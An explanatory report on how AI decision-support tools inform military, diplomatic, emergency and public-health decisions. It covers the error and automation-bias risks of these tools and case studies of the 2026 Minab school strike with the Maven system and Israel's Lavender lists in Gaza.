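# Government decisions in which AI advice could cost or save many lives: military, diplomatic, emergency and public-health cases

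## The decisions and how AI advice enters them

Governments have begun to take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) on life-and-death decisions. Armed forces use it to find and assess targets. Health researchers use it to look for signs of outbreaks in news reports and hospital notes, and companies sell it to the offices that plan for floods and fires. In most of these uses, the software supplies a list, a probability, a summary of reports or a proposal, and an officer, minister or governor still decides whether to act on it.

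AI advice comes from decision-support systems, which rank, forecast, summarise or recommend while a person formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, describes military versions that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals to give a commander an analysis, recommendation or prediction. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action.

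A decision class is a group of decisions of one kind, such as ordering evacuations, that tend to share stakes, time limits and ways of going wrong. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the people using it, can produce a wrong decision. For example, a map may still mark a washed-out bridge as open, or a duty officer may approve everything near the end of a shift. Assurance means the tests, evidence and monitoring that justify relying on a system for a stated use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* defines assurance more broadly, as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. The stated use matters because evidence that a program can recognise hurricane damage from the air gives little reason to trust it to recognise fire damage.

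American official papers now need careful reading, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

### The decision classes

The best-known military uses of AI are in targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, lists the tasks that AI tools assist: fusing intelligence, identifying and tracking objects and people, creating and testing courses of action, estimating collateral damage, and assessing the results of a strike. These tasks involve two kinds of decision. The first is nominating and checking targets, where somebody proposes an object or a person for attack and somebody must confirm that the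 proposal is correct, current and lawful. The second is choosing weapons and plans. According to the ICRC, software in some states already estimates how many civilians an attack would kill incidentally, and commanders use the estimate as one source in judging whether the attack would be proportionate.

A third class of military decision is how to interpret warnings of attack. Officers must judge whether sensor readings or troop movements mean that an attack has begun, and either a false alarm or a missed attack can be catastrophic. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which contains a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and the ICRC's observations on it, adds decisions about whom to detain and for how long.

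Diplomats decide how to respond to another government's move in a crisis, whether to make a commitment such as a security guarantee, what to propose when mediating between enemies, and when to tell citizens abroad to leave. All but the last depend mainly on how other people will react. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data do not exist. CSET was writing about military commanders, but a foreign ministry trying to predict whether a rival will back down has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because crises are few and each differs from the last. Telling citizens to leave is more like ordering an evacuation. Acting too early disrupts lives and offends the host government, but the airport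 may be closed if officials wait too long.

Emergency managers decide whom to warn, whom to evacuate, where to place supplies before a disaster, and where to send help once they have surveyed the damage. These decisions depend on one another, so a poor forecast can delay a warning and then an evacuation. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found 1,179 AI products that might be useful in the field. Most address only a small part of the work, so an agency that wants help with a whole task has to combine several.

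The four public-health decisions concern detecting outbreaks, imposing restrictions, allocating tests and vaccines, and issuing guidance. Public-health research on language models (AI systems that learn from text, answer questions and draft documents) has concentrated on detection. *Large Language Models at Population Scale* (Tang, Wang and colleagues) surveyed 192 papers from 2023 to early 2026 and assigned 53 to surveillance and 18 to forecasting. These counts don't measure how many health agencies use such tools.

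Campbell (2026) observes in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that in large or highly visible emergencies in the United States, decisions that specialists would normally make can pass to elected officials, partly because only those officials hold the legal powers. Governors can suspend laws and move money, but few have training in epidemiology. The hardest choices may therefore fall to people who are less able than specialists to question the AI's advice.

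### The forms that advice takes

A ranking puts candidates in order, and officials work down it until they run out of time, weapons or vaccine. It can flag something that is not there, a false positive, or miss something that is, a false negative. A careful analyst may catch a false positive near the top of the list, but a false negative falls below the cut-off or is missing from the list altogether, so reviewers are unlikely to see it. The number of false positives also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being searched for is in the population. When it is rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds even if the system seldom errs.

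Forecasts give a quantity or a probability, such as the number of hospital admissions in two weeks or the chance that a river floods. Good probability forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which weather services collect daily. Nobody has a comparable record for the outbreak of wars, so a forecast of a 70% chance of invasion is much harder to test.

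A summary condenses more material than an official could read, but it can omit or distort information, and a language model can also invent it. CSET warns that such models can confidently present incorrect information and fabricate justifications for it, and can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. An official who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. A summary is also riskier than it seems because officials may not think of it as advice.

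AI systems can also recommend an action. In the ICRC's example, a descriptive system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one reports 85% confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and proposes long-range artillery as the best response. That proposal includes a judgement about acceptable risk that the percentage does not show. Holland Michel worries that one system may merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output that the user can only approve or reject. The ICRC asks for particular caution with tools that prescribe or predict.

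In practice, these forms overlap. Tang and colleagues include "simulator" among the roles they assign to language models, meaning a model that explores what could happen under different policies. Strictly speaking, a simulator produces only scenarios, but an official who compares a scenario with school closures to one without them has something close to a recommendation.

How the software reaches its output also affects how it fails. Older decision-support systems apply rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples. In the ICRC's illustration, it labels an object a missile according to how closely the object matches others with that label in its training data. Such a system is liable to fail on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike its training data, and its output may look just as confident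 when it does. Campbell gives the example of a forecasting model that fits past influenza seasons in every detail and then performs poorly in a new pandemic, when disease transmission and public behaviour have both changed. She classes this fault as overfitting, or fitting a model too closely to its training data.

### What makes one class more dangerous than another

The stakes depend on the number of lives at risk in each decision multiplied by the number of decisions, and on whatever could stop an error before it causes harm. A single misreading of a nuclear warning could kill millions. A wrong entry on a target list might kill one family, but a list with thousands of entries can do great harm in total.

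Time is the main protection against mistakes. Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut a target search from hours to minutes, or a shorter process from minutes to seconds. Supporters count this as an advantage, and in air defence or a fast-moving fire it surely is one. The ICRC replies that deliberately slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and warns that speed raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Both points can hold if the commander uses the time software saves on collecting information to check it.

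Government decisions differ in how far a mistake can be corrected. A health department can correct its guidance, though the correction will not reach everyone who read the first version, and it can send the next batch of vaccine elsewhere. A military cannot undo a bombing. An unnecessary evacuation costs money and sometimes kills frail people, but residents can return home. If the evacuation order comes too late, officials cannot remedy the mistake.

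Whether anyone learns from an error depends on how soon it becomes apparent. Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast against the actual storm within days. A strike on the wrong building may go unrecognised until someone investigates, and a diplomat who turned down a sincere offer may never learn that it was sincere. When an agency doesn't learn the outcomes, it cannot estimate its system's error rate, and the fault continues to produce wrong advice.

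An enemy, unlike a storm, may study the model used to forecast its behavior. The ICRC notes that enemies can tamper with data, exploit weaknesses and deliberately act in unexpected ways. Training data can therefore lose its value soon after a war begins, so good results in peacetime tests are weak evidence of how a model will perform in the first month of fighting.

The last property is whether one fault repeats across many decisions. Tang and colleagues note that a fact invented by a clinical system may harm one patient, whereas a false epidemic alert can affect whole populations. The ICRC describes a related danger inside a single planning process, where several systems build on one another and an error in one carries into all the later steps.

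The classes differ on these properties roughly as follows:

| Decision class | Lives at stake in one decision | Time to check | Can officials undo it? | When an error shows | Can an opponent interfere? | Does one fault repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating and checking targets | One to hundreds | Minutes to weeks | No, after the strike | Days, months or never | Yes | Yes, across a whole list |
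| Interpreting warnings of attack | Up to millions | Minutes | No, after a launch | Minutes to hours | Yes | Seldom; such decisions are rare |
| Telling citizens to leave | Up to thousands | Hours to days | Yes if too early, no if too late | Days to weeks | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Ordering evacuations | Up to many thousands | Minutes for a fire, days for a hurricane | Yes if too early, no if too late | Hours to days | Rarely | Yes, where districts share a forecast |
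| Allocating tests and vaccines | Few per allocation, many in total | Days to weeks | Partly, in the next round | Weeks to months | Rarely | Yes |
| Issuing health guidance | A small risk to each of millions | Days to months | Yes, slowly | Months to years | Through false information | Yes |

The US legal category of high-impact AI covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. It applies to more than one of these classes of decision.

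### Counting the wrong actions

A simple formula shows how volume, accuracy and human checking combine:

expected wrong actions = number of recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If 1% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 100 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 20 wrong actions follow; if they catch half, 50 do. Halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors that reviewers miss. The danger is that a higher volume of recommendations can also lower the share of errors caught, because reviewers have less time for each one. For example, a staff that handled 1,000 recommendations at the same 1% error rate and caught 80% of the errors would let through two wrong actions. If software raised the volume to 10,000 and the catch rate fell to half, 50 wrong actions would follow. That is 25 times as many wrong actions from ten times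 the volume, even though the software is exactly as accurate as what it replaced.

Reviewers also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the ICRC, this bias is especially pronounced under stress and can persist even when other available information contradicts the output. Someone who launches an attack based on the output alone is in effect a "human rubber stamp". The safety gained by adding a reviewer therefore varies, so an agency that wants to use the formula has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors at the pace and under the pressure of real work.

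The formula fails when reviewers rely on the same faulty record as the machine. The calculation above assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, whatever the cause. But suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database, and reviewers check each recommendation against that same database. They will miss all 40. They still catch 80% of the other 60 and miss 12, which brings the total to 52 wrong actions instead of 20. More reviewers, or more diligent ones, would not help with the 40. Outdated records can also mislead people who aren't using AI. According to RUSI's commentary, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, "appears" to have come from faulty historical data and would count as human error. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source of information, which helps only if that source is independent of the first.

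An average can also hide how errors cluster. If the 100 errors arise separately, each batch of 10,000 recommendations will produce about 20 wrong actions. Suppose instead that a system is nearly always right but has a 1-in-100 chance of a fault that corrupts the entire batch. The expected number of wrong actions per batch is still 20 if reviewers keep catching 80% of errors, but they would all come from the roughly one batch in a hundred that is corrupted, which would produce 2,000. Reviewers would presumably notice thousands of errors at once, unless they were relying on the same corrupted source.

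For some classes of decision, the error rate is hard to define. Advice that a building is a barracks is either right or wrong, but it is harder to judge whether a government should have offered a concession, because nobody observes what would have followed from the alternative. CSET says that questions such as what the enemy will do contain uncertainty that no system can remove. A wrong forecast on such a question may still have been the best anyone could make.

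The formula also leaves out the harm of rejecting good advice. In the example, 9,900 of the 10,000 recommendations were sound. If reviewers reject 2% of those, they discard 198 good recommendations while letting 20 bad ones through. When reviewers reject a recommended target, the strike usually does not happen. That may forfeit a military advantage or endanger the force's own soldiers, but it spares anyone near the target. When they reject a sound evacuation warning, people stay in the path of the fire. A habit of doubting AI advice is therefore sensible in targeting but can be lethal in evacuations, and an agency that counts only the bad advice its staff accepted will miss this difference.

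## Choosing what to bomb: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and several people had approved the target. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir.

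No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. Officials blame an intelligence record that was years out of date, and their accounts differ on how much reliance on AI contributed to the failure to catch the error. The fullest account from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published in September.

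### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what Palantir has since made of it, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The work now runs in a loop:

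1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other reports, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Bloomberg's investigation puts the number of data inputs at more than 150.
2. Commanders request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and the system ranks the entries by strategic importance.
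3. For a given target, the system identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. The commander can select these on the same screen.
4. After the strike, the system processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Stanley considers it a great advantage that one program has replaced the eight or nine that commanders used to consult. But it also means that a wrong entry in the first step carries through to the other three. An officer who had to move between separate programs worked slowly, but might have noticed that two of them had conflicting information about a building.

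Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024, and sources disagree about what it does. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Claude analyses the combined data, recommends targets and suggests what kind of force to use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The practical difference may be small if officers turn most points of interest into targets, but that proportion is not public. None of these accounts links Claude to the selection of the Minab school. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a contract dispute and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

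### The military's case for it

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, argues that AI tools let his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy can react. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), he said that some processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Klare adds the tactical reasoning that if a force can choose new targets as quickly as it destroys the old ones, the enemy has no time to rebuild.

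There is good evidence that Maven speeds up targeting. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour. If a command used it at that rate, 50 reviewers dividing the work would have three minutes for each recommendation.

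The evidence for accuracy is much weaker. A count of targets struck doesn't show how many were the right ones. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate, while journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and the Pentagon has published no error rate. The test results officials have disclosed are old and mostly poor. In Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said that in exercises in late 2023 an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. US officials also told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30% in desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. These results predate the addition of Claude, so they don't show how well the system performed in 2026, but nobody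 has provided better ones.

Moore offered reassurance that a person checks every step involving AI, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". But people checked the Minab target at several stages and apparently noticed nothing wrong.

### From naval base to school

The following chronology combines satellite images, witnesses' accounts and statements by unnamed American officials.

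- Before 2013, the building was part of a base belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.
- Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, according to the New York Times' analysis of satellite images. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and blue and pink paint covered the walls. An image from 2018, which Bloomberg describes, shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.
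- In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. A US official told the Associated Press, for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, that this analyst had identified the building as a school.
- In 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. Their headcount fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one.
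- In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. After diplomatic talks collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, as The New Indian Express relates in its summary of Bloomberg's findings. Staff entered the school site into Maven as a Guard facility, along with the other candidates, and it emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
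- On 28 February, at 9.45 a.m. local time, the strikes began across Iran, according to US officials whom Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites. When the news reached the school, teachers telephoned parents to collect their children. At 10.15, state media announced the closure of schools across the country.
- At 10.45, by the provincial governor's account, the school was hit. Bloomberg's sources say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. One father had picked up his ten-year-old son and driven off ten minutes before he heard the explosions.
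- Within hours, some Pentagon staff knew that the United States was responsible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The number of missiles is still uncertain. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least two missile strikes on the school and an adjacent pharmacy, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three on the whole compound. The two counts are compatible if one missile landed elsewhere in the compound.

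The Pentagon has also said that the school stood inside an active military base. In PBS's *At Iranian school devastated by airstrike*, residents called that a lie and said the area had stopped being a military facility more than a decade ago. According to the Associated Press' reading of satellite images, the school was in the same walled compound as a Guard base, but a fence divided them. Some of its pupils were children of Guard officers, but neither that nor the school's location made it a military target.

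A public health clinic on the old base was also hit. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, report that a wall has separated the clinic from the base only since around 2024 and that it opened in 2025, with the Guard's own commander cutting the ribbon. If planners aimed at the clinic deliberately, only a recent look at the site would have saved it, since the 2019 note could not have done so even in the right database.

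### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to at least 175. Regional newspapers outside Iran reported two of the later counts. In Vietnam, Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* repeats a figure that Minab's prosecutor announced in April and United Nations investigators cited in September. In Paraguay, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a breakdown by the Spanish news agency EFE.

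| Deaths | Who gives the figure | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 | Iranian officials in early March, in the New York Times | Most of them children |
| 168 | Iranian authorities, in the PBS report | 120 pupils aged 6 to 11 |
| At least 165 | Bowman and colleagues | Described only as civilians |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars, in the Associated Press report | 157 identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
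| 156 | Minab's prosecutor, in Báo Gia Lai | 120 pupils |
| 156 (sum of the breakdown) | EFE, in ABC Color | 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 staff, 9 parents and a clinic worker |

The lower figures deserve more trust because they came later and Airwars spent months matching names to its count. The number 168 has become a political symbol in Iran, whose footballers wore it on golden pins when they arrived at the World Cup. The difference between 120 and 123 may be only that a few of the dead children were not pupils. According to EFE's breakdown, most of the pupils who died were boys, although many early reports described a girls' school and The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reported 110 schoolgirls among the dead.

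### Why nobody caught the error

In every account from American officials, one failure was stale data, meaning that a system correctly processed a fact that was no longer true. According to the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the building to Centcom with a code marking it as military, and Centcom officers worked out the coordinates from that. The agency had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, which may be why the entry went uncorrected for so long.

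Armed forces made this mistake long before they had language models. In 1999 the CIA relied on old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check the site against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so the stale record doesn't explain the strike by itself. A playground had been visible at the site for years, which means that either nobody checked the imagery or someone did and didn't recognise a school.

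Haste could explain why nobody checked the target. With more than 1,000 targets in a few days, there was little time for any one of them, and the New York Times reported that verification sometimes lapses at the start of a war. But the compound was a fixed site belonging to a force high on Centcom's list, and analysts could have checked it at any time in the previous seven years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that, before the strike, officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If that is right, what looks like haste was partly a decision to accept the risk.

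The lack of a civilian-harm review is a more promising explanation. According to Bowman and colleagues, civilian-harm teams help to confirm that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists of places such as schools and mosques, and advise on how many civilians are nearby. No member of the Centcom team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that the reasons included the staff cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

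The officials are not sure that a review would have worked. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there already knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that the cuts stopped work on updating it. A reviewer who only compared the target with that list might have found nothing. One who mapped the surroundings from recent images would very likely have seen the play markings. This second kind of review was the most valuable thing the cuts removed, because it did not depend on the faulty database.

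The explanation most directly about AI is that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg's sources could not say why the staff expected this. The staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is a less familiar form of automation bias than accepting a machine's wrong answer. Their expectation was understandable, since people who use a program that combines more than 150 inputs may naturally suppose that it also compares them.

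The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every stage of review. Repeated review is supposed to make mistakes less likely. If five reviewers work independently and each has an 80% chance of catching an error, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). That protection disappears when all five rely on the same faulty record, though their approval probably still makes a sixth person more confident.

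In March, some analysts also suggested that the software itself might have garbled something. Dr Bentley, an expert, told The National that AI models occasionally flip a digit or make something up. Nothing officials have disclosed suggests that this happened at Minab. The missiles hit a building that the database listed as a military target, so invented coordinates aren't needed to explain the strike.

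### The accounts of March and September

On 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike, the New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with haste, incomplete information about the site and the cuts to civilian protection.

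The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a program can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for something it does not do. The later account deserves more weight, since the officials who spoke in September had worked on a nearly complete inquiry, while those who spoke in March were describing preliminary findings. But the September officials were anonymous and could not share everything they knew, and an institution under criticism has some reason to put part of the blame on a contractor's product. The outdated record is by far the best-supported cause. The haste and the staff cuts certainly happened, but nobody can say how much difference they made. The claim about staff expectations rests on a single investigation.

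It is also unclear whether Maven did more than repeat an existing error. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff entered the site into Maven, which later recommended it for the first day. By that account, people had nominated the school years earlier, and Maven placed it near the top of the list. The ranking could still have mattered a great deal, because a lower-ranked site might not have been struck for another week, and somebody might have reviewed it again before then.

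### Palantir's reply and its new checks

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm is not responsible for "the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

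The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether the system's design encouraged a false sense of security. A target list could show when an analyst last verified each entry and from what source, so that an entry left unverified for ten years would stand out. The officials' accounts leave open whether Maven displayed this information, and whether Centcom's trainers told staff that the program did not check the age of its data.

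After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to evaluate without knowing how many they caught, how many they missed and how many false alarms they raised. The Pentagon could test them by planting outdated entries in a test database and counting how many they detect.

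The new functions might not have caught the Minab error by searching the main database for contradictions, because its description of the site was wrong but consistent. To catch it, the tool would have needed access to the separate system that held the 2019 note, or the ability to compare an entry with recent images. Some staff used to assume, without good reason, that Maven would flag stale records. Now that the new functions give them a reason to expect it, they may check unflagged records less carefully.

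### The findings the Pentagon has not released

Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, and officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections. ABC Color reported that, as of 27 November, the Pentagon had not disclosed its conclusions and Washington had not acknowledged responsibility. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

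Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release, first through a proposal to block Hegseth's travel money, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). They then tried through clauses in a defence bill, which was still under negotiation in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a July CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

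A United Nations fact-finding mission said in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding. It concerns the attacking force's duty to verify targets, which applies whatever software the force uses.

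Only the Pentagon can answer most of the remaining questions. It has not said who last verified the record, whether the Defense Intelligence Agency held newer information, what the reviewers saw on their screens, or why Maven recommended the site for the first day. The most important question may be how many other targets were based on records of the same age. If one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets had a comparable fault, there would be 13 such strikes.

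### The 2024 strike in Iraq

The Pentagon may be unable to answer some of these questions even if it wants to. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft carried out more than 85 strikes on seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a deadly attack on US personnel in Jordan. Moore said afterwards that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). One of the strikes, at al-Qaim in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars found reports that up to three civilians were killed there and up to 15 others wounded. US forces said a secondary explosion had caused some of the damage.

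The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, by Airwars and The Independent, reports that when Centcom was asked whether AI had helped to select the target, it replied that it had "no way of knowing". So this case, too, contains no proven AI error. AI may not have played any part in this strike, since Moore was speaking of the operation as a whole.

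This failure of record-keeping undermines the military's argument as much as its critics'. A command that cannot separate its AI-assisted strikes from the rest cannot compare how often each kind kills civilians. It therefore has no sound basis for claiming that the software makes targeting more accurate, and no way to notice if it makes targeting worse. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

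Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products that AI generates. This disclosure helps investigators only if it stays attached to the product in the file on each strike. By the time of the Iran campaign, Maven was so central to Centcom's process that knowing only whether AI was used would have helped them little. They would need the records the software drew on and their dates, the rank it gave the target, the name of whoever checked the site, and the source that person used. For Minab, the dates alone would have shown whether anyone had looked at the site since the playground appeared.

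## Choosing whom to strike: the Lavender lists in Gaza

Members of armed groups are harder to identify than the Minab school, where recent images would have shown a playground. At home, a member looks like any other man on his street, so armies have to infer membership from indirect signs. Software can now do this for a whole population. The best-known example is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence has used in the Gaza war.

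Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine (2024) published in April of that year with its sister publication, Local Call. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, drew on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems.

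### From a score to a list

According to the officers, Lavender learned from data on known militants and then looked for similar people in the rest of the population. Fortune (2024) reports that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army set a threshold and treated anyone who scored above it as a suspected militant. In the first weeks of the war the list held as many as 37,000 people, and Dawn reports that the army relied on it almost completely.

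Officers could not see why a person had scored highly. Longreads (2024), which excerpts the investigation, reports that they also had no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, a single officer could check 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken 20 officers about eight weeks. An army at war could have found 20 officers, so if the 20-second check was normal practice, the reason was more a wish to strike quickly than a lack of staff.

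Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to officers cited in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the attack, the officers said, superiors shouted at their staff to produce more targets.

Internal checks reportedly found that Lavender was wrong in at least 10% of cases, a figure that IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* repeats. How many people each mistake killed depended on how the army carried out the strike. Officers said they preferred to bomb suspects at home, and a companion program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a suspect returned to his family. If he was not a militant, everyone who died in the house was a civilian. In +972 Magazine's later podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*,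 Abraham said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a single low-ranking suspect.

### The military's account

The Israeli military rejects this description. Its statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). A few days later, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as a way to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations, UPI (2024) reported.

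Both sides therefore agree that the software exists and handles information about suspected militants, but they disagree about how staff used its output. A database with a score beside each name becomes a target list, without any change to the software, once commanders order staff to treat everyone above a certain score as a target. The military's description of the program and the officers' accounts of how their units used it could therefore both be correct. The orders that governed its use in late 2023 would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published them.

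### What has come out since

Abraham says the New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilian deaths, but the claim about 20 seconds is less secure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and conclude that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Both explanations could be true, since a commander can accept a low level of confidence and also let his staff hurry. But the 20-second figure came from one officer's description of his own habits, and other units may have taken longer.

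The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) looked for individual victims and investigated a strike on the Obeid family. A surviving relative said the army had killed them based on information from AI, but the newspaper itself wrote only that the system had "apparently" killed such civilians. Abraham has also reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database which implies that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure includes bystanders and people who died in ground fighting, so it can't be used as Lavender's error rate.

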